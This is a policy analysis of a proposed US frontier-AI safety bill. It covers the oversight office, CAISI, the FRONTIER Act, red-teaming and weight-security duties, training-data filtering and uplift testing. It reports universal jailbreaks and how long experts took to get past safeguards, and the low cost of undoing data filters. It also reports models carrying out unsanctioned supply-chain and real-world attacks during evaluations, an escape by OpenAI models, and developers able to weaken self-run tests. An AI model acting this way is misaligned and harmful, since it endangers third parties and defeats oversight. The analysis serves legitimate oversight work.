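If the bill had become law on the day Romney introduced it, the Secretary could have opened the Office as late as 17 June 2025. The Under Secretary would then have had 185 days, until 19 December, to write every standard and regulation. The organisation chart would have been due on 14 December, five days before that deadline.

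Even those 185 days depend on an Under Secretary being in office. The bill sets no deadline for the President to nominate one, and the Senate often takes months to confirm a nominee. An acting official might not be able to serve in the meantime, because the federal vacancies law applies when an officer dies, resigns or cannot do the job, and arguably does not apply to a post that nobody has held yet.

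The work is also hard to do in parallel. The Under Secretary needs an estimate of what attackers can do without AI before finishing a test of how much a model helps them, and needs the test before writing rubrics to score it. The heads of all eight named bodies help design the test. The bill does not exempt the Office from the usual federal rulemaking process, in which agencies normally publish a draft regulation, take comments and answer them before issuing a final version. That process commonly takes a year or more by itself.

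A capable Secretary could have shortened this process by opening the Office early and using NIST's existing work, but the Office still seems unlikely to have met its deadline. Missing it would have mainly harmed the public, because the bill does not pause releases in the meantime. A developer's duty to run the test depends on the Office's regulations, so until these existed, developers could probably have kept releasing models without review. A President who disliked the law could have exploited this by not appointing anyone to lead the Office.

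The reports would have given Congress some indication of how strict the Office was, but the bill requires annual statistics only on the reviews that the Under Secretary carries out. The Under Secretary may also let a model through without a review. The bill does not require a count of those models, though a count would have told Congress more about the Office's strictness. It also does not require any of the reports to be public.

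### The AI Safety Institute's advisory role

When Romney introduced the bill, the government already had a small group that tested frontier models, the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had announced in November 2023 and placed inside NIST. Section 6 allows but does not require the director of NIST, acting through the Institute, to give the Office and developers technical assistance and advice on reducing CBRN and cyber risks. The authorised $50 million is all for the Office, and the Institute has no vote on whether a developer can release a model.

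A good reason to keep the two bodies apart is that companies shared unreleased models with the Institute voluntarily, and their engineers might be much more guarded with an agency that could block a release. But two offices in the same department would then compete for the same few specialists. The people with the most practice at testing models would be at the Institute, which could only advise.

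The bill also mentions the Institute without establishing it in law, so the Institute's survival would still have depended on the Secretary of Commerce.

### How the Institute has fared

The Institute's name changed within six months. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that a week earlier he had described a place where companies could have a model checked and added, "we're not going to regulate it." CAISI stayed inside NIST, and a NIST notice (2025) describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing.

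By November 2026 the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate still rests on voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and its stated priorities are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These are close to the risks in the bill, so the centre's record is a fair guide to whether the Office could have done its job.

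OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the Institute test their models. Burg (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 that provide for evaluations before release. Most of the leading American developers have therefore accepted government testing without a law to compel them, but they have not accepted an obligation to wait for the results before releasing a model.

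The centre has also shown that a small team can evaluate a model fairly quickly. It assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. In July, the month the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the centre and Britain's AI Security Institute produced a preliminary evaluation of it. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits. All three are Chinese models with published weights, which anyone can test without the developer's cooperation. These evaluations therefore provide much less evidence of how the centre would handle an American company that was waiting for permission to sell.

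Writing down a standard method has taken far longer. In early December 2026 NIST was seeking comments on the centre's draft guide to evaluating uplift, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. Measuring uplift is also a central part of the bill's test, which the Under Secretary would have had to finish designing by December 2025. The centre had no such deadline, and a legal duty with more money might have produced a usable test sooner. But the draft arrived three years after the Institute's founding, so it seems unlikely that a new office would have managed the same job, and several others, in 185 days.

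Money is part of the explanation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the centre as tiny and puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In June, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put the figure at $15 million in her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The bill's $50 million would have far exceeded both figures if the Office had received it every year. Spread over four years, it would have come to $12.5 million a year, between the two.

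The centre's leadership has been a worse problem. In April 2026 the administration removed its new head, the AI researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described these events in a letter to Lutnick. Khanna (2026) wrote that many people believed Burns was removed because of hostility to his former employer, Anthropic.

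Khanna also asked Lutnick to explain news reports that someone had blocked the centre from publishing its assessments. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. According to the story in ABC News, critics feared that politics would colour the findings, while others thought that closeness to the President might bring the centre influence and money. The centre has since published guidance again, including the draft on uplift and a document on handling incidents during training and testing, but that does not show that it is free to publish unwelcome results about a particular model.

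The bill would have fixed some of this. A Secretary cannot rename or abolish an office created by law, and the annual reports would have continued even if the White House objected. But the Under Secretary would have had no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, so a President could have removed the regulator after four days just as easily. Requiring Senate confirmation might even have made a dismissal more disruptive, because a replacement would have taken longer to install.

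### The FRONTIER Act and its revision

In 2026, Congress returned to the question of who should regulate frontier AI. Senator Mark Warner's draft, posted by the U.S. Senate (2026), would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

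That month Obernolte and Trahan were also working on a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. They proposed to make CAISI the lead regulator, with $100 million a year and the power to pay technical experts above the standard federal scale. The Secretary would appoint its director. Unlike the Romney bill, the draft would have given the regulatory powers to the body with testing experience.

They dropped the idea within weeks. The bill that they and four other members introduced on 23 July, H.R. 9925, does not mention CAISI. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, went to two House committees. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive reports of safety incidents, and license private "independent verification organizations", which the largest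 developers would have to hire to assess how they manage catastrophic risks. The Secretary of Commerce, not the Under Secretary, could suspend a model in an emergency, including one its developer used only internally.

Private assessors are one answer to the government's shortage of experts, because they can pay market salaries and developers bear the cost. They also create a conflict of interest that the Romney bill's Office would not have had. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tries to control this by requiring assessors to prove their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding, and by allowing the Under Secretary to revoke a licence. The government would still need people with enough expertise to judge the assessors' quality.

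It is unclear where the staff would come from. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the only provision creating the Under Secretary is one line in the definitions, which says that the Secretary of Commerce makes the appointment. All the other under secretaries of Commerce need Senate confirmation. The July text has no section establishing an office, authorises no money and gives no special hiring power, yet it sets 180-day deadlines for the main regulations. The post predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office".

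The Romney bill seems more careful than the FRONTIER Act. It provides for a confirmed head, a staffing plan and a small sum of money, and it allows twice as long for the rules. The FRONTIER Act does better on keeping its threshold current, but its Under Secretary could only raise the threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation, not lower it. The threshold could therefore miss dangerous models if they come to need less computing.

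Trahan has since returned to a design closer to Romney's. On 19 November 2026, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service, she released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later. Her revision would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. That addresses the complaint about the missing office, but an assistant secretary ranks below an under secretary, and confirmation would again use some of whatever time the final text allows for writing the rules.

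## Red-teaming and security duties while a model is being built

The Under Secretary could block a model only at release, but developers would have had duties long before then. Section 8(c) of the U.S. Senate text requires them to follow the Under Secretary's standards for red-teaming "and other appropriate techniques". They must also follow cybersecurity standards that protect the model's weights, and report to the Under Secretary on how they have implemented both sets of standards.

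### Required standards

The bill would make red-teaming duties binding: the Under Secretary would issue "required standards", which developers "shall implement" or face fines. The sponsors made the duty sound optional. A release from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan said the bill would help developers "identify red-teaming best practices", and FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* likewise described the new office as "aimed at assisting frontier AI model developers". The voluntary help is in a different section, which lets NIST offer advice that nobody has to take. The drafters did slip twice by using the word "guidance", in their list of the Under Secretary's functions and in the clause on developers' reports. A company could cite that word to resist the standards, but it would probably lose.

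The Under Secretary writes the standards with NIST, the Energy Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They could build on *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, voluntary draft guidance from July 2024 in which NIST asked developers to anticipate misuse, protect their models from theft and measure the risk before release.

Red-teaming only finds flaws, but the words "other appropriate techniques" let the Under Secretary require developers to act on what testers find. The standards may address only CBRN and cyber risks, and only methods for reducing them "during the development and training of such models, including during data curation and processing". Data curation means choosing and cleaning the material a model learns from. The Under Secretary could therefore tell a developer what data to leave out before training starts, a far-reaching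 power for an office best known for reviewing finished models.

To comply on biological risks, a developer might first remove documents about dangerous pathogens from its training data and train the model. Virologists and security specialists could then try to get hazardous help from it. The developer could train the model to refuse such requests, add separate programs that check questions and answers, and have the specialists try again before it reports to the Under Secretary. Researchers have tested most of these steps since the sponsors wrote the bill.

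### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents. The strict filter removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version sent the flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, a small AI model that sorts text, which cleared nearly half of them. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

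The team then tested the models on biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not suffer. Filtering also held up much better than safeguards added after training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models with those safeguards.

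Filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone supplied, such as through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with such a tool could read the material directly, so the model would probably add little. This argument is reasonable for simple facts, but less so for a long technical paper that a novice could not follow alone.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the 2025 filter's tenfold improvement would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming the attacker has suitable data and knows how to train a model. Their own experiments used models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and compared the resulting models with unfiltered ones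 of the same size.

The filter was highly selective. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, scaling from the smallest model size to the largest improved the filtered model 99% as much as the unfiltered one on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones. However, retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for under $80, even at the largest size. In its list of publications, Britain's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, described the method in October 2026 as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable".

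Another approach is to train the model against the unwanted subject. *DETER* (2026) tested this using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. In the largest model, which had about a billion parameters, undoing this training took about 20 times as much retraining as undoing a filter. The retraining still needed only 0.010% as many tokens as the original training.

All these models are far smaller than those the bill would cover. By the rule of thumb given earlier, each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train, and the bill's threshold is more than 4,000 times higher. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering worked better and was harder to reverse in larger models. It might therefore hold up better in a covered model, but the trend may not continue that far.

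Whether a filter's durability matters depends on who has the weights. Customers of a closed model normally can't retrain it freely, so a filter is a sensible layer of protection as long as nobody steals the weights. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a fully capable one. If a model's weights are published, a filter that costs $100 to reverse would do little to stop a determined group with the right data and skills.

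Letting officials set standards for training data also raises a political objection. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same methods can remove historical events and viewpoints, and that filtered public datasets can shape other models without their developers' knowledge. The bill's limit to CBRN and cyber risks is a fairly good defence, because a standard against political material would plainly exceed it. The limit protects ordinary biology less, because a keyword filter as blunt as the strict one would also remove a lot of text that a vaccine researcher might want a model to know.

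### How well safeguards hold

Red-teamers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. A "universal" jailbreak works on many different harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. It also describes progress between two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's biological safeguards and more than 7 hours to get past the second's.

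That progress is uneven. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, gave figures of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) also said that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Safeguards against misuse for hacking may have improved since then. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that his team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team shares such findings with companies so they can fix the problem.

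The need for seven hours of expert work would deter many amateurs, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. It would not stop a hostile government, one of the threats the sponsors named. AISI also cautions that getting an answer does not prove that the answer is correct or that a beginner could use it.

More capable models have not been reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, AISI found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect fit). It concluded that resistance depended mostly on how much effort a company put into its defences. This is probably the best argument for binding standards, because careless companies can't rely on their models becoming more secure as they become more capable.

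OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a large red-teaming effort. One part of the automated red-teaming used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100 chips or their equivalent. It found new jailbreaks that produced help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private red teams then found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, separately tested whether the safeguards blocked harmful biology requests without blocking harmless ones.

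| Measure of biology safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's score for safe responses to the most severe requests | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| OpenAI's score for not refusing harmless requests | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Harmful requests refused, SecureBio | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests allowed, SecureBio | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra is safer than its predecessor on both tests, but it serves people with harmless questions somewhat less well. Anyone who saw only OpenAI's score of 0.998 would think the problem was nearly solved, but in SecureBio's test Astra didn't refuse about one in six harmful requests. The results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different questions, but they show how much a score depends on who chooses the questions. The Under Secretary could have made developers' results easier to compare by prescribing a common method.

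A small company that fine-tuned a covered model could not afford anything like OpenAI's programme. The bill allows but does not require the Under Secretary to write lighter standards for such companies.

Limiting the standards to "development and training" is also a problem because much of Astra's protection works after release. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology or hacking, a second model examines them and blocks dangerous answers, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that keep trying. AISI partly credits recent progress to similar monitoring and quick repair of newly found jailbreaks. The Under Secretary could presumably require a developer to build such a system, but probably could not use these standards to make the company keep it running and up to date, even though attackers keep looking for weaknesses after release.

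### When the model itself attacks

The bill defines red-teaming to include searching for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" related to CBRN or cyber risks. MIRI had wanted tests for harm that a model causes by itself. This wording covers some of that harm, because a model that hacks a company without instructions poses a cyber risk. If a court treated unreleased models as covered by the bill, the standards could therefore have required stronger isolation during training, which might have helped to prevent OpenAI's models from escaping in 2026.

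OpenAI and an outside tester, AISI, have given different impressions of the same model, Astra. OpenAI found that Astra respected security boundaries better than its predecessor, but cautioned that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings may be right because the tests differed, but an office that relied on OpenAI's report might have seen only the reassuring finding.

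Testing can be dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents at AISI took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, and it has tightened security around its evaluations. The Romney bill's definition of red-teaming does not mention where testing takes place. A later House bill, posted by the Office of Representative Lieu, defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment". The Under Secretary could have added that condition to the standards, and it looks essential after the AISI incident.

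### Protecting the weights

Section 7 requires CISA to set standards for protecting model weights "and other sensitive information". CISA must consult the National Security Agency, NIST and the Under Secretary. It can write new standards or adopt existing ones, and may draw on the advisory bulletins that security agencies publish jointly. Using existing work is a practical way to save time, but the bill sets no deadline for these standards, although the red-teaming standards are due within a year. Developers would have had no security standards to implement under this section until CISA acted.

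The missing deadline is a serious flaw because theft can undo most of the other protections. A thief with the weights can run the model without the company's monitors. The thief can also retrain it to stop refusing requests and teach it material that was filtered out of its training data, and the company can't repair the stolen copy.

Developers already take some precautions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company encrypted Astra's checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and isolated its development systems more strictly. It also required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. These measures are sensible, but listing them doesn't establish whether they would keep out a foreign intelligence service.

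The duty makes little sense for a company that fine-tunes a model with published weights, because the company would have to protect a slightly altered version of something anyone can download. The bill gives CISA enough freedom to deal with this by setting different levels of security for different models.

### Progress reports

In the 2024 framework, the senators suggested only that developers "could be required" to report on their safeguards and cybersecurity. The bill requires these reports and gives the Under Secretary a year to set the procedures, including rules to protect trade secrets.

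The Office could have learned much more from the reports than companies tell the public. By August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results. Public disclosures can still contain very little detail. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". A regulator could not tell from this whether the company had removed anything about pathogens.

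Voluntary commitments have also left gaps. Sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The bill requires developers to report on "implementation", so a company could truthfully say it had carried out the required red-teaming but omit an alarming result, unless the Under Secretary's procedures required its disclosure. The bill mentions verification only for cybersecurity, where the procedures "may" include ways for the Office to check a developer's claims. The first real check on red-teaming might not come until the review before release.

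### The notice before training

The bill leaves out the notice before training that the 2024 framework would have required, as well as the framework's requirement that developers tell the regulator when they are developing a frontier model.

The omission makes the power over data curation harder to use. A developer has to filter its data before training begins. If the Office learned only near release that a company had ignored the standard, the Under Secretary could fine the company or demand stronger safeguards, but the model would already have been trained on the material. Removing it properly could require retraining the model, at enormous cost. An official would find that much harder to demand than a change of plan at the start, particularly once the company had announced a release date.

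Some risks also arise before release, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists internal misuse, theft and harmful actions by autonomous systems among them. An office that does not know a model exists cannot check its security or arrange for the right experts to be available.

The Secretary of Commerce could have fixed part of this problem. Section 8(e) allows, but does not require, regulations that set timelines for developers' duties, so the Secretary might have required the first progress report before training. The definition of a developer helps, since it includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of a covered model. But a company could argue that its model was not yet "accessible to users in the United States" and so was not covered.

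Developers would have had some reason to object to a notice, because the timing and size of a training run are commercially sensitive, but under the bill they would already have to give the Office more sensitive information, which it would have to protect. A notice could have given only the company's name, a start date and the expected training compute, a figure that any developer near the threshold would need to work out anyway to know whether the law applied.

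## The pre-deployment test and its baseline

Developers would have had to complete a test before deploying a finished model. The sponsors called it a "take-home test" in the joint release from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan. Under section 5(c) of the U.S. Senate text, the Under Secretary designs the test, the developer runs it and submits the results, and the AI Safety Review Office grades them with standardised rubrics, which are scoring guides that define each grade in advance.

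### Capability and safeguards

The test must determine whether the model can produce outputs that pose CBRN or cyber risks "in a manner that is increased compared to baseline risk", and whether it "has incorporated sufficient safeguards" against producing them. A model can do well on one part and badly on the other. For example, a model that has extensive information about pathogens but reliably refuses to discuss them does badly on capability and well on safeguards.

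Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The two would have the same capability result but different safeguards results, which is why capability and safeguards need to be kept separate. Whether Mythos is safe enough depends largely on how well Anthropic vets its customers, which no test of the model's output can measure. The bill does not specify whether the company would owe the Office one set of results for both or a set for each.

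Testers also need a different version of the model for each part. To measure what the model can do, they need a version that does not refuse requests, because refusals could give a capable model a low score. To check the safeguards, they need the version that customers will get. The bill does not mention this distinction, so the Under Secretary would have to require both versions.

The meaning of "incorporated" could be disputed, because many of the best safeguards are separate programs that monitor a model's conversations. A developer could probably count them, since the Under Secretary's eventual decision depends on whether the developer has sufficiently reduced the risk, by whatever means. But those programs aren't included when a developer publishes a model's weights. MIRI (2024) told Romney's office that regulators should treat a model with public weights as if it had no safety training.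 A test on those terms would be much harder for open-weight developers to pass, but it would match what an attacker gets.

Safeguards can also change after the test. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, as it explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. In August it cut those blocks by about 85%, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The change was probably good for biologists, but under the bill the developer would have tested the more restrictive launch version, and section 5(c) does not require a new test when a company loosens its filters.

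The bill also never states how large an increase over baseline is too large. The baseline appears only in the part of section 5(c) about capability. The clause on rubrics leaves it out, so on a literal reading a model could fail for repeating dangerous facts from a chemistry textbook, though a sensible Under Secretary would ignore outputs that add nothing to what people can already do. The rubrics would set the pass mark, probably the most important number in the scheme. Congress would receive them for information but would not need to vote on them.

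### What counts as the baseline

The bill defines baseline risk as a measure of a person's ability to create a CBRN or cyber threat "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". A natural way to turn this into a number is to set two groups the same task, give only one of them the model, and subtract:

uplift = success rate with the covered model − success rate without it

Under this wording, the comparison group loses access only to covered models. People in that group could still use search engines, textbooks and any AI model outside the bill's definition, which in practice mostly means models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer. The invented figures below show how much difference this makes.

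| What a person can use | Success rate | Uplift from the covered model |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model | 20% | |
| Smaller, uncovered model | 12% | 8 points |
| Internet only | 5% | 15 points |

Under the bill, the uplift is 8 points. It would be 15 if the regulator compared the model with the internet alone. If smaller models then improved until their users succeeded 18% of the time, the covered model's uplift under the bill would fall to 2 points, even though the model would be as dangerous as before and attackers in general would be better off.

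It is fair to judge a release by the harm it adds, since blocking a model achieves little if an attacker can get nearly the same help elsewhere. But the Office has no power over those other sources. As models the bill doesn't cover improve, the test gets easier to pass while the danger it was meant to prevent grows. The Under Secretary could guard against this by also setting a limit on the success rate itself, since the bill requires a comparison with the baseline but doesn't forbid other measures of the same risks.

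This had become a practical concern by late 2026. McCandlish said most of the year's Claude releases were below the compute threshold, and all of those would belong in the baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations. Anthropic has not said whether Opus 5.5 is below the threshold. If it is, a covered model as capable as Mythos 5.1 could show almost no uplift over the baseline, at least if attackers can get around Opus 5.5's safeguards.

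By contrast, the definition excludes every covered model from the baseline, including those already on sale, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous release by pointing to an equally dangerous covered competitor. If a rival's covered model already lets attackers succeed 19% of the time, the new model's uplift in the example is still 8 points, not 1. This stops companies from gradually increasing the danger by each adding a little to what the last one released.

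The definition is vaguer about whose ability the Office should measure. Since a "person" can be an individual or an entity, it could mean a biology student or a state weapons laboratory. The student has almost no ability to make a weapon and may gain a lot from a model, while the laboratory could already make one but might save months. A single "level of baseline risk" can't describe both, let alone cover germs, nerve agents, dirty bombs, nuclear devices and malware. The Under Secretary would need several baselines and would have to keep measuring them. The bill sets a deadline for designing the test but no schedule for revising it.

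### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public attempt to measure biological uplift in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, they tried to teach themselves the main steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to deliver gene therapies.

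The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to choose the materials they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group with internet access but no AI tools, and 77 to a group that also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

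The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus.

| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | −1.4 points |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.5 points |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | +17.2 points |

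On the main measure, the uplift was slightly negative, but the groups differed by a single person, so this is very weak evidence either way. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about −9 to +6 points. The AI models might have been useless or nearly doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work proved far harder than they had expected. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

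Other results lean towards a modest benefit. People with AI got their cell cultures to work about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, partly because few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

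The models' weaknesses help explain why the benefit was small. In the cloning task, they often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors that a beginner can't easily notice. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for manual work that people learn by watching others.

A regulator reading this in 2026 could reasonably conclude that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but not that those models were safe, and even less that current ones are. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. An attacker might have more skill, more time and better models than their participants had, although a real attempt would also be harder because it would require obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory,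 which the participants did not have to do.

The trial also does not measure uplift in the bill's sense, because the comparison group had no AI at all. Of the three companies' models of that period, Epoch AI had placed only Claude Opus 4 above the bill's threshold. If participants with AI relied mainly on models below the threshold, their results are closer to a measure of the bill's baseline than to a measure of a covered model's effect.

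Repeating the trial with the right comparison would take many more people. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With the invented rates from earlier, comparing 20% with 5% takes about 72 people per group, close to the size of the actual trial. Comparing 20% with 12%, as the bill would require, takes about 325 per group. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in the laboratory and published about six months after they finished. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 seven weeks apart, so the Office could hardly require such a trial before every release. It would need quicker substitutes, perhaps with an occasional large trial to check whether they are valid.

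### What developers have found

Developers already rely on such substitutes. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, looked for human uplift trials at seven companies and found one, at Anthropic. The institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, another also had Claude without its safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The trial tested planning, not laboratory skill, and the comparison group again had no smaller models to use.

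Anthropic now sorts its models by two thresholds. A model meets the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It meets CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare specialists that a well-funded team would need to create new ones. In the system card, the report released with Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether the model meets CB-1 and treats it as though it does. Anthropic concluded that the model does not meet CB-2.

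To make that judgement, Anthropic had specialists work with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rate its uplift from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Reviewers caught scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and doses that the model had guessed. Testers who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, which suggests that an expert would get more out of it than a novice.

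Mythos 5.1 appears more capable on automated tests. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, on which human experts average 0.221. It also exceeded Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for notable capability on two long tasks about obtaining a pathogen. But when asked to design DNA fragments that would evade suppliers' screening and still assemble into a virus, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts the scores predict whether a design would work biologically.

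The gap between these scores and the laboratory trial's results is partly due to a year of progress in the models, but surely also to the fact that answering virology questions is easier than keeping cells alive. An Office that relied on question sets as a cheaper substitute for laboratory trials would overstate what a beginner could do.

Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's graders, who estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model. Still, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The figures for working without the model are opinions, not results from a comparison group, so they are a weak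 basis for the baseline the bill requires.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but he complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher score would have changed its conclusion. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. The bill would address the first criticism by requiring the Office to write its rubrics before it scored anyone, but it does not address the second.

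The evidence on hacking is easier to collect, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network and count how often it gets in. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation it reported, but saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. The bill's test does not require novelty, since a model that let many more people carry out familiar attacks would also raise cyber risk above baseline. The baseline probably also changes fastest for cyber risk, given how cheaply the open-weight GLM 5.3 could already build working browser attacks. A cyber baseline measured in January might be badly out of date by the summer.

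### Developers testing themselves

MIRI's objection to companies assessing themselves applies only partly to the test, since the Office grades the results. But the developer runs the test unsupervised, and the score depends heavily on how much effort the testers put into eliciting the model's capabilities. The developer wants to release the model, and it will get a reassuring result if it allows the model little computing time or writes poor prompts.

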